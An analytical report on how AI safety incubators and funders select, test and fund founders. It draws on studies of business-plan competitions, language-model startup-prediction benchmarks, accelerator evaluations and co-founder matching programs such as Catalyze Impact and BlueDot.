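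In their example, a project costs $110 and has a 1 percent chance of being worth $10,000. It returns $100 on average, so it isn't worth funding. But suppose an experiment succeeds one time in ten, and success raises the project's chance of working to 10 percent. The project is then worth $1,000 on average, or $890 after subtracting the $110. Since that happens one time in ten, the experiment is worth running if it costs less than $89.

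The value of the experiment depends heavily on how much it reveals. If a good result raised the chance of success only from 1 to 2 percent, the project would be worth $90 after costs, and the experiment only $9. A small grant to a founder is therefore a good test only if the first few weeks or months show whether the project will work.

Grants to new AI safety organizations already follow this pattern to some extent. Kidd told Haimes that the big nonprofit funders often provide three to six months of seed funding for a first version. BlueDot used a much shorter first stage in its May 2026 round, according to an AI-generated summary on the *Opportunities Board*. Teams with a strong pitch received $5,000 immediately and could receive up to $45,000 more after two weeks of progress. The best teams could receive as much as $200,000 in total. BlueDot therefore risked only 2.5 percent of the maximum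 grant before seeing any work. During the two weeks, it could also see whether the founders acted on their own, which is hard to judge while they are in its office.

Two weeks is enough to build a prototype or sign up a first user, but probably not to learn whether a new research agenda is any good. *Financing Entrepreneurial Experimentation* (Nanda and Rhodes-Kropf, 2015) points out that the costs of experimenting can change the direction of innovation as well as its speed. Venture capitalists, for example, largely gave up on companies that produce renewable energy because they couldn't find out whether a plant worked without building a big one. If AI safety funders rely on short stages, founders will have a reason to choose projects that show early progress, even though some of the most useful research may take longer to show any.

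Small grants also work as a test only if the funder is willing to stop funding. Cutting off a founder the funder has met and liked is uncomfortable, especially when a research nonprofit can nearly always report some progress. It can also hurt the founder, who in a field with so few funders may have to explain to everyone they approach next why they received the $5,000 but not the $45,000. Kerr and colleagues note that the stigma of failure can deter people from experiments worth trying.

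## How well can anyone pick the winners from a pool of applicants?

Programs that fund some founders and reject others assume they can tell which founders will do well. To check this, someone has to score every applicant and find out years later what became of them, including the ones the program rejected. Economists have done this with business-plan competitions and startup mentors, and computer scientists have recently tried something similar with language models.

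### What judges' scores predicted

The largest of these competitions was YouWiN!, a Nigerian contest for entrepreneurs aged 40 or younger that drew 23,844 applications in 2011. A basic screening kept 6,000 people, who were offered a four-day course on writing a business plan, and 4,517 submitted one. To identify the businesses most likely to succeed, twenty trained judges scored the anonymous plans out of 100 on ten set criteria, spending 30 to 45 minutes on each plan. McKenzie and Sansone, in *Predicting Entrepreneurial Success is Hard*, compared the scores with the outcomes of about 2,100 applicants three years later.

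The scores barely predicted how the businesses would do. Among applicants who didn't win a grant, those with higher scores were no more likely to be in business, and their businesses had no more staff, sales or profit. Among the winners, higher scores went with slightly more staff, but this link weakened once McKenzie and Sansone accounted for high scorers' larger grants. Yet among winners still in business, a firm near the top in size had five times as many employees as one near the bottom.

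McKenzie and Sansone looked for reasons why the judges might have done so badly. The judges' overall impression was no better a guide than the total score, which suggests that the weight given to each criterion wasn't the problem. Of the ten criteria, only the applicant's ability to manage was associated with better results on every measure, and only among applicants who didn't win.

Scores on 12 abstract-reasoning puzzles were a better predictor than the judges' scores. Guessing that every non-winner was still in business would have been right 58.8 percent of the time. Using the judges' scores didn't improve on that, but using the puzzle scores raised it to 67.1 percent. Men and older applicants also did better, though a program that selected on sex or age would be discriminating. Even without sex and age, short lists of predictors chosen by economists predicted better than the judges did.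 Neither a questionnaire on grit, which Catalyze asks for, nor willingness to take risks predicted anything.

Judges did better in a smaller competition that Fafchamps and Woodruff (2014, *Identifying Gazelles*) ran in Ghana for businesses with 2 to 20 employees. They surveyed 335 owners, 141 of whom defended a short business plan before a panel of three or four judges. The businesses that panels ranked higher grew faster over the next two years. A survey of the owners' reasoning, numeracy, schooling and financial knowledge cost much less and explained more of the differences in growth, but the panels' rankings still improved the survey's predictions.

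Meeting the owners may have helped the Ghanaian judges. They were also judging existing businesses. McKenzie and Sansone point out that these had been running for nine years on average, so their past sales and profits were available as predictors. Most of the Nigerian applicants were proposing new firms. Founders with a record are probably easier to judge, which is a reason to give applicants a small task before choosing among them.

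Even in Ghana, judges on the same panel often disagreed. The median gap between the most and least favorable judge was almost 1.2 standard deviations. With a gap that size, one judge could put a business in the top 27 percent of those they had seen while another put it in the bottom 27 percent. If a program relies on one interviewer, its choices may therefore reflect that interviewer's taste as much as the founders' merits.

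Fafchamps and Woodruff had expected the panels to struggle. They cite the psychologists Kahneman and Klein, who argued that experts forecast more accurately when outcomes are reasonably predictable and when they have made the same judgment many times and quickly learned whether they were right. People who choose AI safety founders have none of these advantages. They make a few dozen choices a year at most, the results take years to appear, and experts disagree about what counts as a good result.

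A venture's field may also affect how well experts can judge it. Scott, Shu and Lubynsky (2015), in *Are “Better” Ideas More Likely to Succeed?*, studied whether ratings of early ideas in a mentoring program at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology predicted which ones reached the market. The later version, *Entrepreneurial Uncertainty and Expert Evaluation*, covers 537 ventures rated by 251 experienced entrepreneurs, investors and executives, who read short summaries without meeting the founders. The founders never saw the ratings, so a high rating couldn't have encouraged them.

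The experts could tell better ventures from worse ones, but only in hardware, energy, life sciences and medical devices. Success in these sectors depends heavily on whether a technology works, and someone with the right training can partly judge that from a page of text. The same may be true of proposals for technical safety tools. Fellowships and advocacy groups depend more on how people respond to them, so they are probably more like the sectors where the experts could not tell good ventures from bad.

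### Do machines pick better?

McKenzie and Sansone also gave three machine-learning methods 566 facts about each Nigerian applicant, ranging from business sector to number of siblings. The methods did about as well as the economists' short lists. Picking a tenth of the businesses at random would find 10 percent of the top tenth by staff or profit. Using the judges' scores found 13 to 16 percent, and using the machine-learning methods or the simpler models typically found about 20 percent. The test set held only about 210 businesses for each comparison, so the differences between methods could be due to luck.

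Language models can assess founders from their career histories without any training on past results. *VCBench* (Chen, Ternasky and colleagues, 2025) tested nine models on the profiles of 9,000 founders, mostly American. The profiles covered each founder's education, jobs and earlier companies, with names, places and dates removed. A founder counted as successful if the company was sold or went public at a value above $500 million, or had raised more than that. Nine percent of the founders met this standard. The table converts the results for four of the models to a pool of 1,000 founders, 90 of them successful.

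| Model | Founders picked | Picks who succeeded | Successful founders missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 5 | 3 | 87 |
| GPT-5 | 7 | 4 | 86 |
| GPT-4o | 50 | 15 | 75 |
| Gemini-2.5-Flash | 494 | 62 | 28 |

More than half of the cautious models' picks succeeded, but the models missed nearly all the founders who did. Gemini-2.5-Flash found most of the successful founders by picking half the pool. *LLM-AR* (2025), which combines a language model with explicit rules, performed similarly to the cautious models. In the two test results the paper reports in detail, 58 and 67 percent of the system's picks succeeded, but it found only 7 and 9 percent of the successful founders.

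Chen and colleagues conclude that several of the models beat leading venture capital firms, but they list good reasons to doubt the comparison. By their definition, 9 percent of the startups in the test succeeded, compared with only 1.9 percent of startups overall and 5.6 percent of those that leading firms back at the start. If GPT-4o caught the same share of successes and wrongly picked the same share of failures in a realistic pool, about 7 percent of its picks would succeed, slightly more than for the leading firms. Investors also can't choose from every startup, because they compete for deals and see only some of them.

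The test is probably easier than real selection in two other ways. Under its definitions, a company sold for $100 million is neither a success nor a failure, so the test seems to include few borderline cases. The models were also trained on text written after most of these companies had succeeded or failed. Removing names stopped them from identifying most founders, but a model may still have learned which industries did well in the 2010s, and each profile gives the industry.

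All nine models are now old, and newer ones are much more capable at most tasks, but they may not do much better here if the profiles contain too little information. *When Career Data Runs Out* (2026) describes more than 120 experiments on the same benchmark, meant to find out how much career data can predict. The experiments used the underlying records because the written profiles leave out some details, such as the fact that a founder has never taken a company public.

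Other researchers use different data or predict more common outcomes. Maarouf, Feuerriegel and Pröllochs (2024), in *A Fused Large Language Model for Predicting Startup Success*, used 20,172 Crunchbase profiles and found that companies' descriptions of themselves helped predict success, though founders could rewrite these descriptions if they knew a model was using them. *PHBench* (2026) tests whether a product's launch on the website Product Hunt predicts the company's next large funding round. *DIALECTIC* (2026) lists earlier work that also found common events easier to predict than rare ones. In one 2019 study, the best model identified 40 percent of the companies that raised another round but only 3 percent of those that were acquired.

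AI safety has too few past founders to train such a system. In the Nigerian data, predictions got substantially worse when McKenzie and Sansone trained their model on fewer than about 250 businesses. Zurek guessed that people start at most a few tens of AI safety organizations a year, so collecting 250 might take a decade, and researchers would still have to agree on which ones had succeeded. A general language model doesn't need this data, but it has learned about success mostly from companies.

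### Fifty places for a thousand applicants

Imagine that 1,000 people apply to an incubator with 50 places, and 100 of them would succeed if admitted. The table shows what happens at different levels of validity, assuming that scores and later performance both follow a bell curve.

| Validity of the scores | Founders chosen who succeed | Share of those chosen | Good founders rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
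| 0 (picking at random) | 5 | 10% | 95 |
| 0.1 | 7 | 14% | 93 |
| 0.3 | 12 | 24% | 88 |
| 0.5 | 19 | 39% | 81 |
| 1 (perfect) | 50 | 100% | 50 |

A validity of 0.5 is probably out of reach. In the Nigerian competition, the judges' scores had a validity close to 0. The best predictions of staff, sales or profit reached about 0.36 for people who didn't win. For winners, they reached about 0.39 for staff but stayed below 0.2 for sales and profits. GPT-4o's result in the test by Chen and colleagues is roughly what a validity of 0.4 would produce, though that test was probably too easy. A careful incubator might therefore hope for a validity between 0.1 and 0.3.

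At 0.3, selection more than doubles the success rate, so it is well worth doing. But the incubator still rejects 88 of the 100 good founders. Fifty of them would be rejected even under perfect selection, because there are only 50 places. The other 38 are rejected because the scores are poor.

This affects how many people a program should take. The next 50 applicants in the ranking would include about nine who succeed, compared with 12 in the first 50. So doubling the number of places would add more successful founders than raising the validity from 0.3 to 0.5, which would add seven. Doubling the places would also bring in about 41 more people who fail, and they would use money and mentors' time. Small first grants like BlueDot's $5,000 reduce the money spent on them.

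However, a larger intake is riskier if failed projects can do harm. Scores that can't identify the best founders may not identify the dangerous ones either, and none of these studies measured harm. A program that shares Cleo's worry about founders who speed up dangerous AI would have to check for that risk separately, whatever the size of its intake.

A rejection is weak evidence about a founder's chances of success. At a validity of 0.3, 88 of the 950 rejected applicants (9.3 percent) would have succeeded, compared with 10 percent of the original pool. Someone with a good plan therefore has little reason to give up after one rejection, and programs have little reason to hold an earlier rejection against an applicant.

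A second program could do nearly as well choosing only from applicants the first had rejected. If its scores also had a validity of 0.3 and its mistakes were unrelated to the first program's, about 11 of its 50 picks would succeed. It would do worse if it asked the same referees or looked for the same background. AI safety programs share many advisers and funders, so their mistakes probably overlap. An applicant rejected by one program may learn more from a funder outside that circle than from another program inside it.

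### Are weak applicants easier to spot than strong ones?

Selectors often say they can rule out the losers even if they can't pick the winners. In the invented pool, dropping the bottom fifth on scores with a validity of 0.3 would lose only about 8 of the 100 good founders, while dropping the bottom half would lose 29. Chen and colleagues got a similar result with Gemini-2.5-Flash, which lost 31 percent of the successful founders when it discarded half of its pool.

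This doesn't mean that the scores are better at detecting weakness than strength. Even scores that aren't very accurate can be used to drop a fifth of the applicants without losing many who would succeed. It's also easy to be right about a rejection when most applicants would fail anyway. In this pool, 96 percent of the people in the bottom fifth would fail, but so would 90 percent of people rejected at random. A selector who remembers many correct rejections may therefore have very little skill.

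McKenzie and Sansone also found no sign that low scores from the Nigerian judges predicted failure, even though some plans scored as low as 3 out of 100. But all of these applicants had passed a first screening that rejected three-quarters of the pool.

McKenzie and Sansone think that screening probably removed many weak applicants. They cite a study from Sri Lanka in which background, ability and attitudes helped to distinguish people likely to stay self-employed from those likely to hire staff. But they couldn't test the screening, because the people it rejected never wrote a plan for the judges to score. The initial application score almost always predicted results at least slightly better than the judges' long review of the plans, though both predicted them poorly.

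A criterion can also stop predicting success once applicants have been screened on it, as may have happened with the coding test at MATS. Only 5.5 percent of young Nigerians had been to university, compared with 64 percent of those invited to the course, and among those who then submitted plans, education no longer helped to predict success. If nearly all of an AI safety program's applicants have completed a research fellowship, another credential on a CV will probably do little to help it choose among them.

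Some applicants screen themselves out. In Ghana, about 30 percent of the business owners never came to the planning course that Fafchamps and Woodruff offered, and only 42 percent reached the panel. Some of those who dropped out may have been too busy running a good business, so asking applicants to do more work to find the committed ones may also screen out strong ones.

The studies therefore agree fairly well that selectors are bad at ranking people who have already passed a first screening. It is less clear whether they are good at removing weak applicants, because researchers rarely follow the people rejected at the first stage. Investors' results are consistent with some skill. According to Chen and colleagues, 3.2 percent of startups backed by the accelerator Y Combinator succeed, against 1.9 percent of startups in general, but part of that advantage may come from the help the accelerator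 gives its companies.

### Picking winners or making them?

A program's graduates may do well because it chose good founders (a selection effect) or because it helped them (a treatment effect). YouWiN! makes it possible to separate the two cleanly, because the organizers gave 480 of the 1,200 grants to the top scorers and awarded the other 720 by lottery among the remaining semi-finalists. Winning a grant by lottery made people more likely to start a business or keep one going, and raised their sales, profits and number of staff.

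Three years later, 93.6 percent of winners were running a business, compared with 58.4 percent of the applicants who hadn't won. The judges' scores predicted so little that most of this gap probably came from the grants, which averaged almost $50,000. Survival is therefore a poor test of founders while they have outside funding. Praising an incubator because all of its nonprofits still exist would be just as misleading if their first grants haven't run out.

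Few programs are willing to admit applicants by lottery, so researchers often compare applicants just above and just below the admission cutoff, a method called regression discontinuity. In an invented example, a program scores applicants out of 100 and admits everyone with 70 or more. Afterward, 35 percent of those admitted and 10 percent of those rejected raise money, a gap of 25 points. An applicant who scored 70 is almost the same as one who scored 69, so the difference in outcomes near the cutoff shows roughly what admission adds. If 30 percent of those just above the cutoff raise money and 20 percent of those just below it do, admission adds about 10 points. The other 15 come mostly from choosing better applicants, provided the program helps strong and borderline founders about equally.

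The method needs scores for rejected applicants and a cutoff that staff stick to. If the cutoff is 70 and staff raise a favorite's score from 69 to 70, the applicants just above the cutoff will no longer be comparable with those just below it. The result applies only to applicants near the cutoff, so it can't show how much the program helps its best founders.

*Financing Innovation* (Howell 2017) used this method on small companies that had applied for research grants from the US Department of Energy. Program officials ranked the applications, and according to the National Academies, funding decisions closely matched the ranking. An early grant roughly doubled a company's chance of later raising venture capital. An earlier draft, *Financing Constraints as Barriers to Innovation* (Howell 2014), found that the chance rose from 10 percent to 19 percent. Companies that were short of money benefited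 more. Howell thinks investors probably didn't treat the grant as a sign of quality. These findings are about the effect of grants and don't show whether the officials were good at ranking.

Gonzalez-Uribe and Leatherbee (2017), in *The Effects of Business Accelerators on Venture Performance*, also compared applicants around the cutoff at Start-Up Chile, an accelerator for young companies. Funding and shared office space had no detectable effect, but companies that also received business teaching did significantly better. In Ghana, Fafchamps and Woodruff gave some business owners customized management training and found no benefit 14 months later. Neither money nor teaching works everywhere, so an incubator can't assume that its own mix of the two helps.

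Hallen, Cohen and Bingham (2020), in *Do Accelerators Work?*, compared companies that had joined some leading US accelerators with companies they had almost accepted. Although the accelerators looked alike, some helped their companies substantially and some didn't. The near misses are a much fairer comparison than startups in general, but they may still have been slightly weaker than the companies that got in.

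Programs can also help founders by getting them to stop sooner. *How Do Accelerators Impact the Performance of High-Technology Ventures?* compares about 900 companies from 13 accelerators with 900 similar ones. The accelerator companies closed earlier and more often, and those that closed had raised less money. A separate comparison with rejected applicants supported this. The paper suggests that feedback shows founders sooner whether their company is any good. An AI safety program that persuades two people to drop a bad plan in the first week saves their time and a funder's money, but this will look like a failure if the program counts only organizations founded.

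A funder may also prefer founders whom a grant would help most, rather than those who would succeed without it. The Nigerian judges looked for likely successes, and the people they favored didn't benefit more from the grant. According to McKenzie and Sansone, new businesses with higher scores gained, if anything, less from it in the first year, and by the third year the scores made no difference to the gain. In AI safety, the strongest applicants are the most likely to find money elsewhere, so a program that competes for them may add less than its results suggest.

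The programs in this field are too small to measure their own effect on applicants near the cutoff. By the usual statistical standards, detecting the 10-point difference in the invented example would take nearly 300 founders on each side of the cutoff, and an incubator that admits ten people at a time would take decades to reach that number. Several programs could pool their records, or draw lots among borderline applicants as YouWiN! did. Either approach would work only if the programs first agreed on what to score and kept track of the people they rejected.

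## How are co-founders matched, and how often does it work?

Selection scores predict a single founder's performance poorly, and pairs are even harder to judge because two capable people can work badly together. Programs have tried three approaches. Some have strangers try out several possible partners. Others run events and databases where people look for their own partners. BlueDot, which began by matching strangers, now mostly admits pairs who already know each other. None of these programs seems to have published how many of its pairs lasted, so the evidence consists of announcements, a few founders' accounts and some arithmetic.

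### Pairing strangers in a cohort

Catalyze Impact's pilot began online, with possible co-founders working on joint projects. Hiring research supports using tests that resemble the job, and these projects resemble it fairly closely. A pair went on to London only if the two partners and Catalyze staff all agreed.

A second opinion from staff is useful because people who have spent weeks on a proposal may not want to drop it, especially if everyone else has already paired off. Staff have seen the other pairs and have less invested in this one. But they also want the program to produce organizations, so they aren't neutral.

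A month is too short for participants to try working with most of their possible co-founders. Catalyze's original plan was for up to 20 people, so suppose that ten researchers and ten generalists join, which allows 100 researcher-generalist pairs. If everyone starts a project with a new partner each week, four weekly rounds test 40 of those pairs, and each researcher works with only four of the ten generalists.

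If each pair has a 5 percent chance of fitting, meaning that both people would want to found something together after trying it, about five of the 100 pairs would fit, and the four rounds would find two of them. Each researcher would have a 19 percent chance of finding a partner in four rounds, or 40 percent if there were time to try all ten generalists.

Catalyze hoped for much more than this. One of its 2023 targets was for at least three in five participants to find a co-founder through the program and still be working with them four months after it ended. Reaching that in four weekly rounds would require roughly one pair in five to fit, even ignoring cases where two researchers want the same generalist. Staff can improve the odds by choosing which pairs to try, but they have to predict who will fit among people they have just met.

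Catalyze also warned potential donors that cutting the cohort from 20 people to 16 would lower the share who found a partner, because participants would have less choice. In this example, that is true only if people can choose well before working together. If they pick partners at random, each person gets four trials in a month with either cohort size. A longer online phase would help more than a larger cohort.

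Catalyze Impact's pilot ended with 11 organizations. Its published list shows seven with one founder, three with two, and one, the brain-emulation company Netholabs, with three. Nine of the 16 founders (56 percent) therefore had a partner. Catalyze didn't report how the four teams met, and some may have joined the pilot as a team. The founder of TamperSec, which makes security hardware for AI chips, was listed alone even though he had also had support from Entrepreneur First, an investor that recruits individuals to form startup teams. He may not have wanted a partner.

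A list like this shows founders' situations at only one moment. In 2026, Ronak Mehta, one of the seven solo founders, published an account of his partnerships before and after it. He had found a partner during the program, but they split up toward the end of January 2025. He and Jacques Thibodeau, another of the seven, then built Coordinal Research, which aimed to automate safety research. They parted in October. Mehta began working with a third partner in November, but that partnership ended in late January 2026. He has since put the organization into hibernation.

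By Catalyze's measure, Mehta and Thibodeau would probably count as a success, because they were still working together four months after the program. Adding them to the nine founders in teams gives 11 out of 16, or 69 percent, which beats the target. The true figure is lower if any of the four teams had formed before the program, or if other people took part online and left without a partner. The four-month measure also misses later splits, such as one at nine months.

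Mehta doesn't blame the program, and he told Catalyze that its co-founder matching had contributed directly to Coordinal's founding. He describes all his partners as great people who acted in good faith. His case suggests that a few weeks of joint projects can show whether two people enjoy working together, but that other problems take months to appear.

An earlier program, the Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project, had trouble even getting to that stage. It ran from April 2020 to May 2021 and tried to start organizations that would benefit the distant future, including some on AI risk. Its staff's retrospective describes a ten-week fellowship for ten people, who arrived without fixed ideas and worked an average of 16 hours a week. Some formed pairs, and the fellowship produced seven groups, so if each fellow belonged to just one group, at least four were working alone. Funders offered one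 team $30,000 for three months, but the team was unlikely to accept. The staff concluded that a future version should require more hours, pay more attention to how the fellows got on, and prioritize co-founder matching.

Ambitious Impact's (AIM's) Charity Entrepreneurship program gives co-founders more time to develop an idea after they are matched. In the round that starts in February 2027, which is for animal welfare only, participants get a co-founder and a problem to work on during an eight-week program, six weeks of which are online. Each pair then has a funded three-month phase to look for a solution before pitching for money. When asked how the program would place a specialist, AIM replied that staff would most likely match that person with a generalist. They were also open to a specialist founding alone, or to two specialists founding together if their skills fit exceptionally well.

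Catalyze may have moved away from matching within a cohort. In a March 2026 copy of its website, kept by Longterm Wiki's *The Program*, the organization describes its current focus as "highly customized" one-to-one support, which includes introducing founders to possible collaborators. It says it has incubated about 15 organizations, only four or so more than came out of the pilot. One-to-one introductions don't require 20 people to be looking at the same time, but staff do need to know enough people to introduce.

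### Leaving founders to search for themselves

Events do the opposite, offering many meetings with very little time in each. At *AI Safety Co-Founder Matching*, an evening in San Francisco, the organizers planned for everyone to talk to about 15 people for two minutes each, in groups arranged by experience and interest. Only 13 people had signed up. They could form 78 pairs, nearly twice as many as the invented cohort tests in a month, and all of them could have met within 26 minutes. But two minutes is only enough to learn what somebody wants to work on and perhaps rule them out. The organizers left another 20 minutes for longer conversations.

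A bigger event, hosted by the AI Safety Founders community, drew 50 people, whom the organizers grouped by the problem they were working on. If they split evenly into five groups, each person would have nine others to meet instead of 49. Grouping this way makes sense if a shared problem matters more than complementary skills, but it could separate researchers from people who can run an organization. AI Safety Founders also keeps a database of vetted people looking for a co-founder, which they can join without an idea.

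For commercial founders, the best-known database is probably the matching platform of the accelerator Y Combinator, where people find and contact possible partners themselves. *How I "dated" 19 potential co-founders to find the right one* (2021) describes a search of about 18 months, in which one founder met 12 candidates on that platform and seven through referrals and other sites. The founder met four of the 19 in person and formed partnerships with two of them. One partnership ended after a few months because the product had to change in a way that one partner no longer found interesting. The other began in 2021.

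One lasting match from 19 candidates is about 5 percent, the same rate as in the invented cohort, but this is only one person's search, so the agreement may be a coincidence. The writer also chose whom to meet, which should have raised the odds. Both partners were among the four people the writer had met in person. Meeting may have helped, but the writer presumably met the most promising candidates, so the good fit may already have been apparent.

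The search went through about one candidate a month. People in a cohort can test potential co-founders faster, and all of them have set aside time to look. Someone who searches alone can keep a job and wait for the right person, but a founder who thinks a problem is urgent may not want to spend 18 months searching. The people who do wait may be those with the least reason to hurry.

A co-founder can also be recruited like an employee. *International Co-Founder Matching Analysis* (Raymond, 2025) includes HR services among the organizations that match or recruit co-founders. In AI safety, the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) advertised for a second co-founder to turn its support for university AI safety groups into a separate organization. The first co-founder, Agustín Covarrubias, had already spent a couple of months on the plan. CEA paid for the second person's work until late July, and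 the longer commitment depended on the project raising money.

This method requires a project that is ready for someone to join, and often there isn't one. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project tried it with 15 promising ideas, each backed by a respected "patron" who would advise the founder. Its staff contacted 50 potential founders, and 24 percent applied, so some people were willing to take on someone else's idea. Only one of the 15 ideas got as far as the patron assessing candidates. For the rest, the patron lost enthusiasm, or the idea needed more development or more support than the staff could promise. The staff had to match founders to an idea and an adviser as well as to each other, which is harder than matching two people.

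### BlueDot's change of method

BlueDot Impact's first incubator began as an intensive, in-person version of its AGI Strategy Course, to which it invited seven people at its London office in the autumn of 2025. On the first day, staff realized they were going to run something more like an incubator and told the participants. By Wednesday, the group was working in pairs and developing pitches. BlueDot admits that some people felt "whiplash" because they had signed up for a course, and that there was no final pitch day and too little time to act on the plans.

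As the section on testing applicants described, staff could tell on the first day that no two participants would start something together. They called the participants "sharp" and blamed their own failure to select for fit. They also thought that mixing technical people, policy people and generalists had made it harder to get into detail. For later rounds, they planned to interview applicants, ask for writing samples, explain the week's purpose more clearly, and attract people who would come as pairs, such as friends, classmates or existing co-founders.

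Seven people were likely to be too few from the start, because they make only 21 pairs. If each pair has a 5 percent chance of fitting, there is about a one-in-three chance that no pair fits. The table shows the chance that groups of different sizes contain no good pair, assuming every pair is equally likely to fit and one pair's fit doesn't depend on another's.

| People in the group | Possible pairs | No pair fits, if 2% of pairs do | If 5% do | If 10% do |
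|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 82% | 60% | 35% |
| 7 | 21 | 65% | 34% | 11% |
| 10 | 45 | 40% | 10% | 1% |
| 20 | 190 | 2% | Under 1% | Under 1% |

If each pair had a 5 percent chance of matching, three more people would have cut the chance of failure from 34 to 10 percent. But pairs aren't independent, because someone who doesn't want to found anything can't match with anyone. If two of the seven had come only for the course, BlueDot would have had five people and ten pairs, and it would have failed more often than not. So one bad week is very weak evidence about whether strangers can be matched, and better evidence that a group this small, recruited for something else, won't contain a match.

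Even so, Exona, the startup that BlueDot funded, came out of that group. According to BlueDot Impact's *Can Insurance Make AI Systems Safer?*, its founders, Daniel Reti and Luca Ambroz, are quantitative analysts who both left Bank of America to start it. They probably knew each other from work before the incubator, but BlueDot hasn't explained how they met, or how a company with two founders came out of a group in which no two people were going to found anything together. Perhaps only one of them attended, or perhaps the staff were thinking only of new pairs. If the two met at the bank, the one success from BlueDot's first attempt at matching was not a result of the matching.

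When BlueDot Impact announced Incubator Week rounds for November and December 2025, it was still inviting the most entrepreneurial people from its courses, and they didn't have to bring anyone. Incubator Week is now for people who have a friend, colleague or co-founder to try it with. BlueDot still accepts the occasional outstanding solo applicant, who spends the week on threats, possible projects and a pitch, not on finding a partner. Staff tell other people without a partner that they have very likely already met their co-founder and should think back over past collaborators, colleagues and friends. Those who still can't think of anyone can try BlueDot's matching database.

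This advice is plausible, because two people who have worked together for two years have already seen each other miss a deadline, deal with a bad manager and change their minds, and no program can reproduce that in five days. But a good colleague may still be a bad co-founder, because colleagues seldom have to agree on what the organization is for or how to divide its money. BlueDot's week makes participants face some of those questions while they still have their jobs. BlueDot asks applicants to be ready to quit if the week goes well, and ideally to tell their employers what they're considering.

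A program that asks for pairs leaves applicants to do the hardest part of the search, finding a partner, and loses the chance to help people who know nobody suitable. Someone who has spent five years at an AI company can think of 20 possible partners, while a capable manager from another industry may not know any AI safety researchers. Matching inside a program would help the manager most. Pairs from the same workplace are also likely to have similar skills. For example, both of Exona's founders were quantitative analysts, and both of Wiser Human's worked in digital risk management. If most research organizations need a researcher and a generalist, admitting ready-made pairs will often bring in two researchers or two generalists.

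The change also makes the program's results harder to interpret. If BlueDot admits pairs, most of its graduates will have a partner whether or not the week helped them. A fairer measure would be how many pairs decided not to go ahead, and how many of the rest were still together a year later. Splitting up by the end of the week counts as a success because the pair has no shared company to divide.

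### Do teams do better than solo founders?

Mehta doubts the assumption behind all this effort, that a founder is better off with a partner. He thinks the advice to find a co-founder is partly a hedge for funders, who presumably want somebody to carry on if one founder leaves. Founders bear the burden of that hedge, because most startups fail anyway and so many founders spend a lot of time with partners who won't work out. He thinks that both of his later splits were right, and that he should have made them sooner or worked alone from the start.

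His own account also contains a good argument for the opposite view. He counts building an organization, research engineering and running cloud infrastructure as three jobs, and for long periods he did them alone while raising money. When a friend couldn't work out how to use his app, he realized it was much further from finished than he had thought, which a partner might have noticed earlier. By then he was burned out, and he decided to stop unless somebody funded him.

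An organization with co-founders can still close when some of them leave. The Longtermist Entrepreneurship Project closed because one of its three founders left for another job in the fall of 2020, another decided to go to graduate school, and the third wasn't interested in running it alone.

Research on whether companies do better with co-founders is mixed. In McCarthy and colleagues' data, startups with larger teams were more likely to go public, buy another company or be bought. But *Sole Survivors*, by Jason Greenberg and Ethan Mollick, found that among businesses that had raised money on the crowdfunding site Kickstarter, those with a solo founder tended to last longer than those with a team. They also earned more than businesses started by pairs.

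Both results may be right. A company trying to go public needs a lot of people and money, and investors tend to prefer teams. A small business selling a product can survive longer with one founder because it has only one person to pay. A research nonprofit that hopes to employ 30 people is more like the first, and an independent researcher with two assistants is more like the second.

Neither study assigned partners at random, so we can't tell how much difference a partner made. A founder who can persuade someone to quit a job and join them may do well because of that ability rather than because of the partner. Some solo founders also started in teams. Mehta, for example, appeared on Catalyze's list as a solo founder shortly after his first partnership ended. Counting founders after such splits makes teams look better relative to solo founders, because people whose partnerships failed are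 counted as solo. Counting founders at the start avoids this bias.

Whether to look for a partner depends on how likely the partnership is to last. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a founder has a 10 percent chance of building a useful organization alone, 20 percent with a partner who stays, and 5 percent after a split, because the split uses up money and months. Pairing up then gives a better average chance than working alone only if more than one partnership in three lasts. If half last, the average is 12.5 percent, and if a quarter last, it is just under 9 percent. A trial is therefore valuable even if it mostly produces rejections, because it raises the share of partnerships that last and ends the others before they use up much money or time.

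They also suggest that programs shouldn't turn down a strong founder for being alone. BlueDot makes exceptions, and Constellation welcomes solo founders. Requiring everyone to find a partner by a set date would push people into the weakest pairs, since those still unmatched near the deadline can only choose from one another.

### Do 65 percent of startups fail because co-founders fall out?

People who run matching programs often cite some version of the claim that as many as 65 percent of high-potential startups fail because of conflict among co-founders. BriefGlance's *Venture Vets Launch Catalyst to Engineer Startup Teams From Scratch*, for example, attributes this figure to research that includes work by the Harvard Business School professor Noam Wasserman. Catalyst, the program it describes, is supposed to reduce the risk through careful matching.

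Taken literally, the claim that conflict caused 65 percent of venture-backed startups to fail is hard to believe, because only about 55 percent of those in Kerr and colleagues' figures lost money for their investors. The claim could hold only if "failure" includes a good number of companies that made money.

The research doesn't seem to support the more sensible reading either, that 65 percent of the failures were due to conflict. The figure appears to come from a survey of venture capitalists that Michael Gorman and William Sahlman published in 1989, which Wasserman cited in *The Founder's Dilemmas*. The investors blamed problems in the management team for 65 percent of the failures among their companies. A management team can include hired executives as well as founders, and it can be weak without any conflict, for instance if nobody in it knows how to sell. The investors had also picked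 the companies themselves, so they may have preferred to blame the managers rather than their own judgment of the market.

If 55 percent of venture-backed startups fail, and management problems cause 65 percent of those failures, then about 36 percent of all venture-backed startups fail because of management problems. That is a rough upper limit on the share that fail because their founders fall out. Founder conflict would account for only some of the management problems, and the survey doesn't measure how many.

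It's often unclear what should count as conflict. The writer who met 19 candidates split from the first partner because the product had changed, and they stayed in touch. Mehta lists at least five reasons for Coordinal's failure, including slow and insufficient funding, doing too much, showing his work to too few people, and competition from the big AI companies' own tools. A researcher who had to record a single cause could enter "co-founder split" and be partly right. Conflict is common enough to plan for, but the 65 percent figure can't be used to estimate how many organizations better matching would save.

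### What a pair should settle before committing

Mehta chose not to explain why his partnerships ended, except to say the reasons were standard, but the facts he gives show which decisions can cause trouble. He and Thibodeau divided their work roughly as a chief technology officer and a chief executive would. They were unsure for a long time whether to become a nonprofit or a company. In August 2025, they were building separate prototypes. Thibodeau's was mostly extensions to an existing coding tool, and Mehta's was a complete system for automating research. After the split, Mehta wanted nothing more to do with for-profit incentives.

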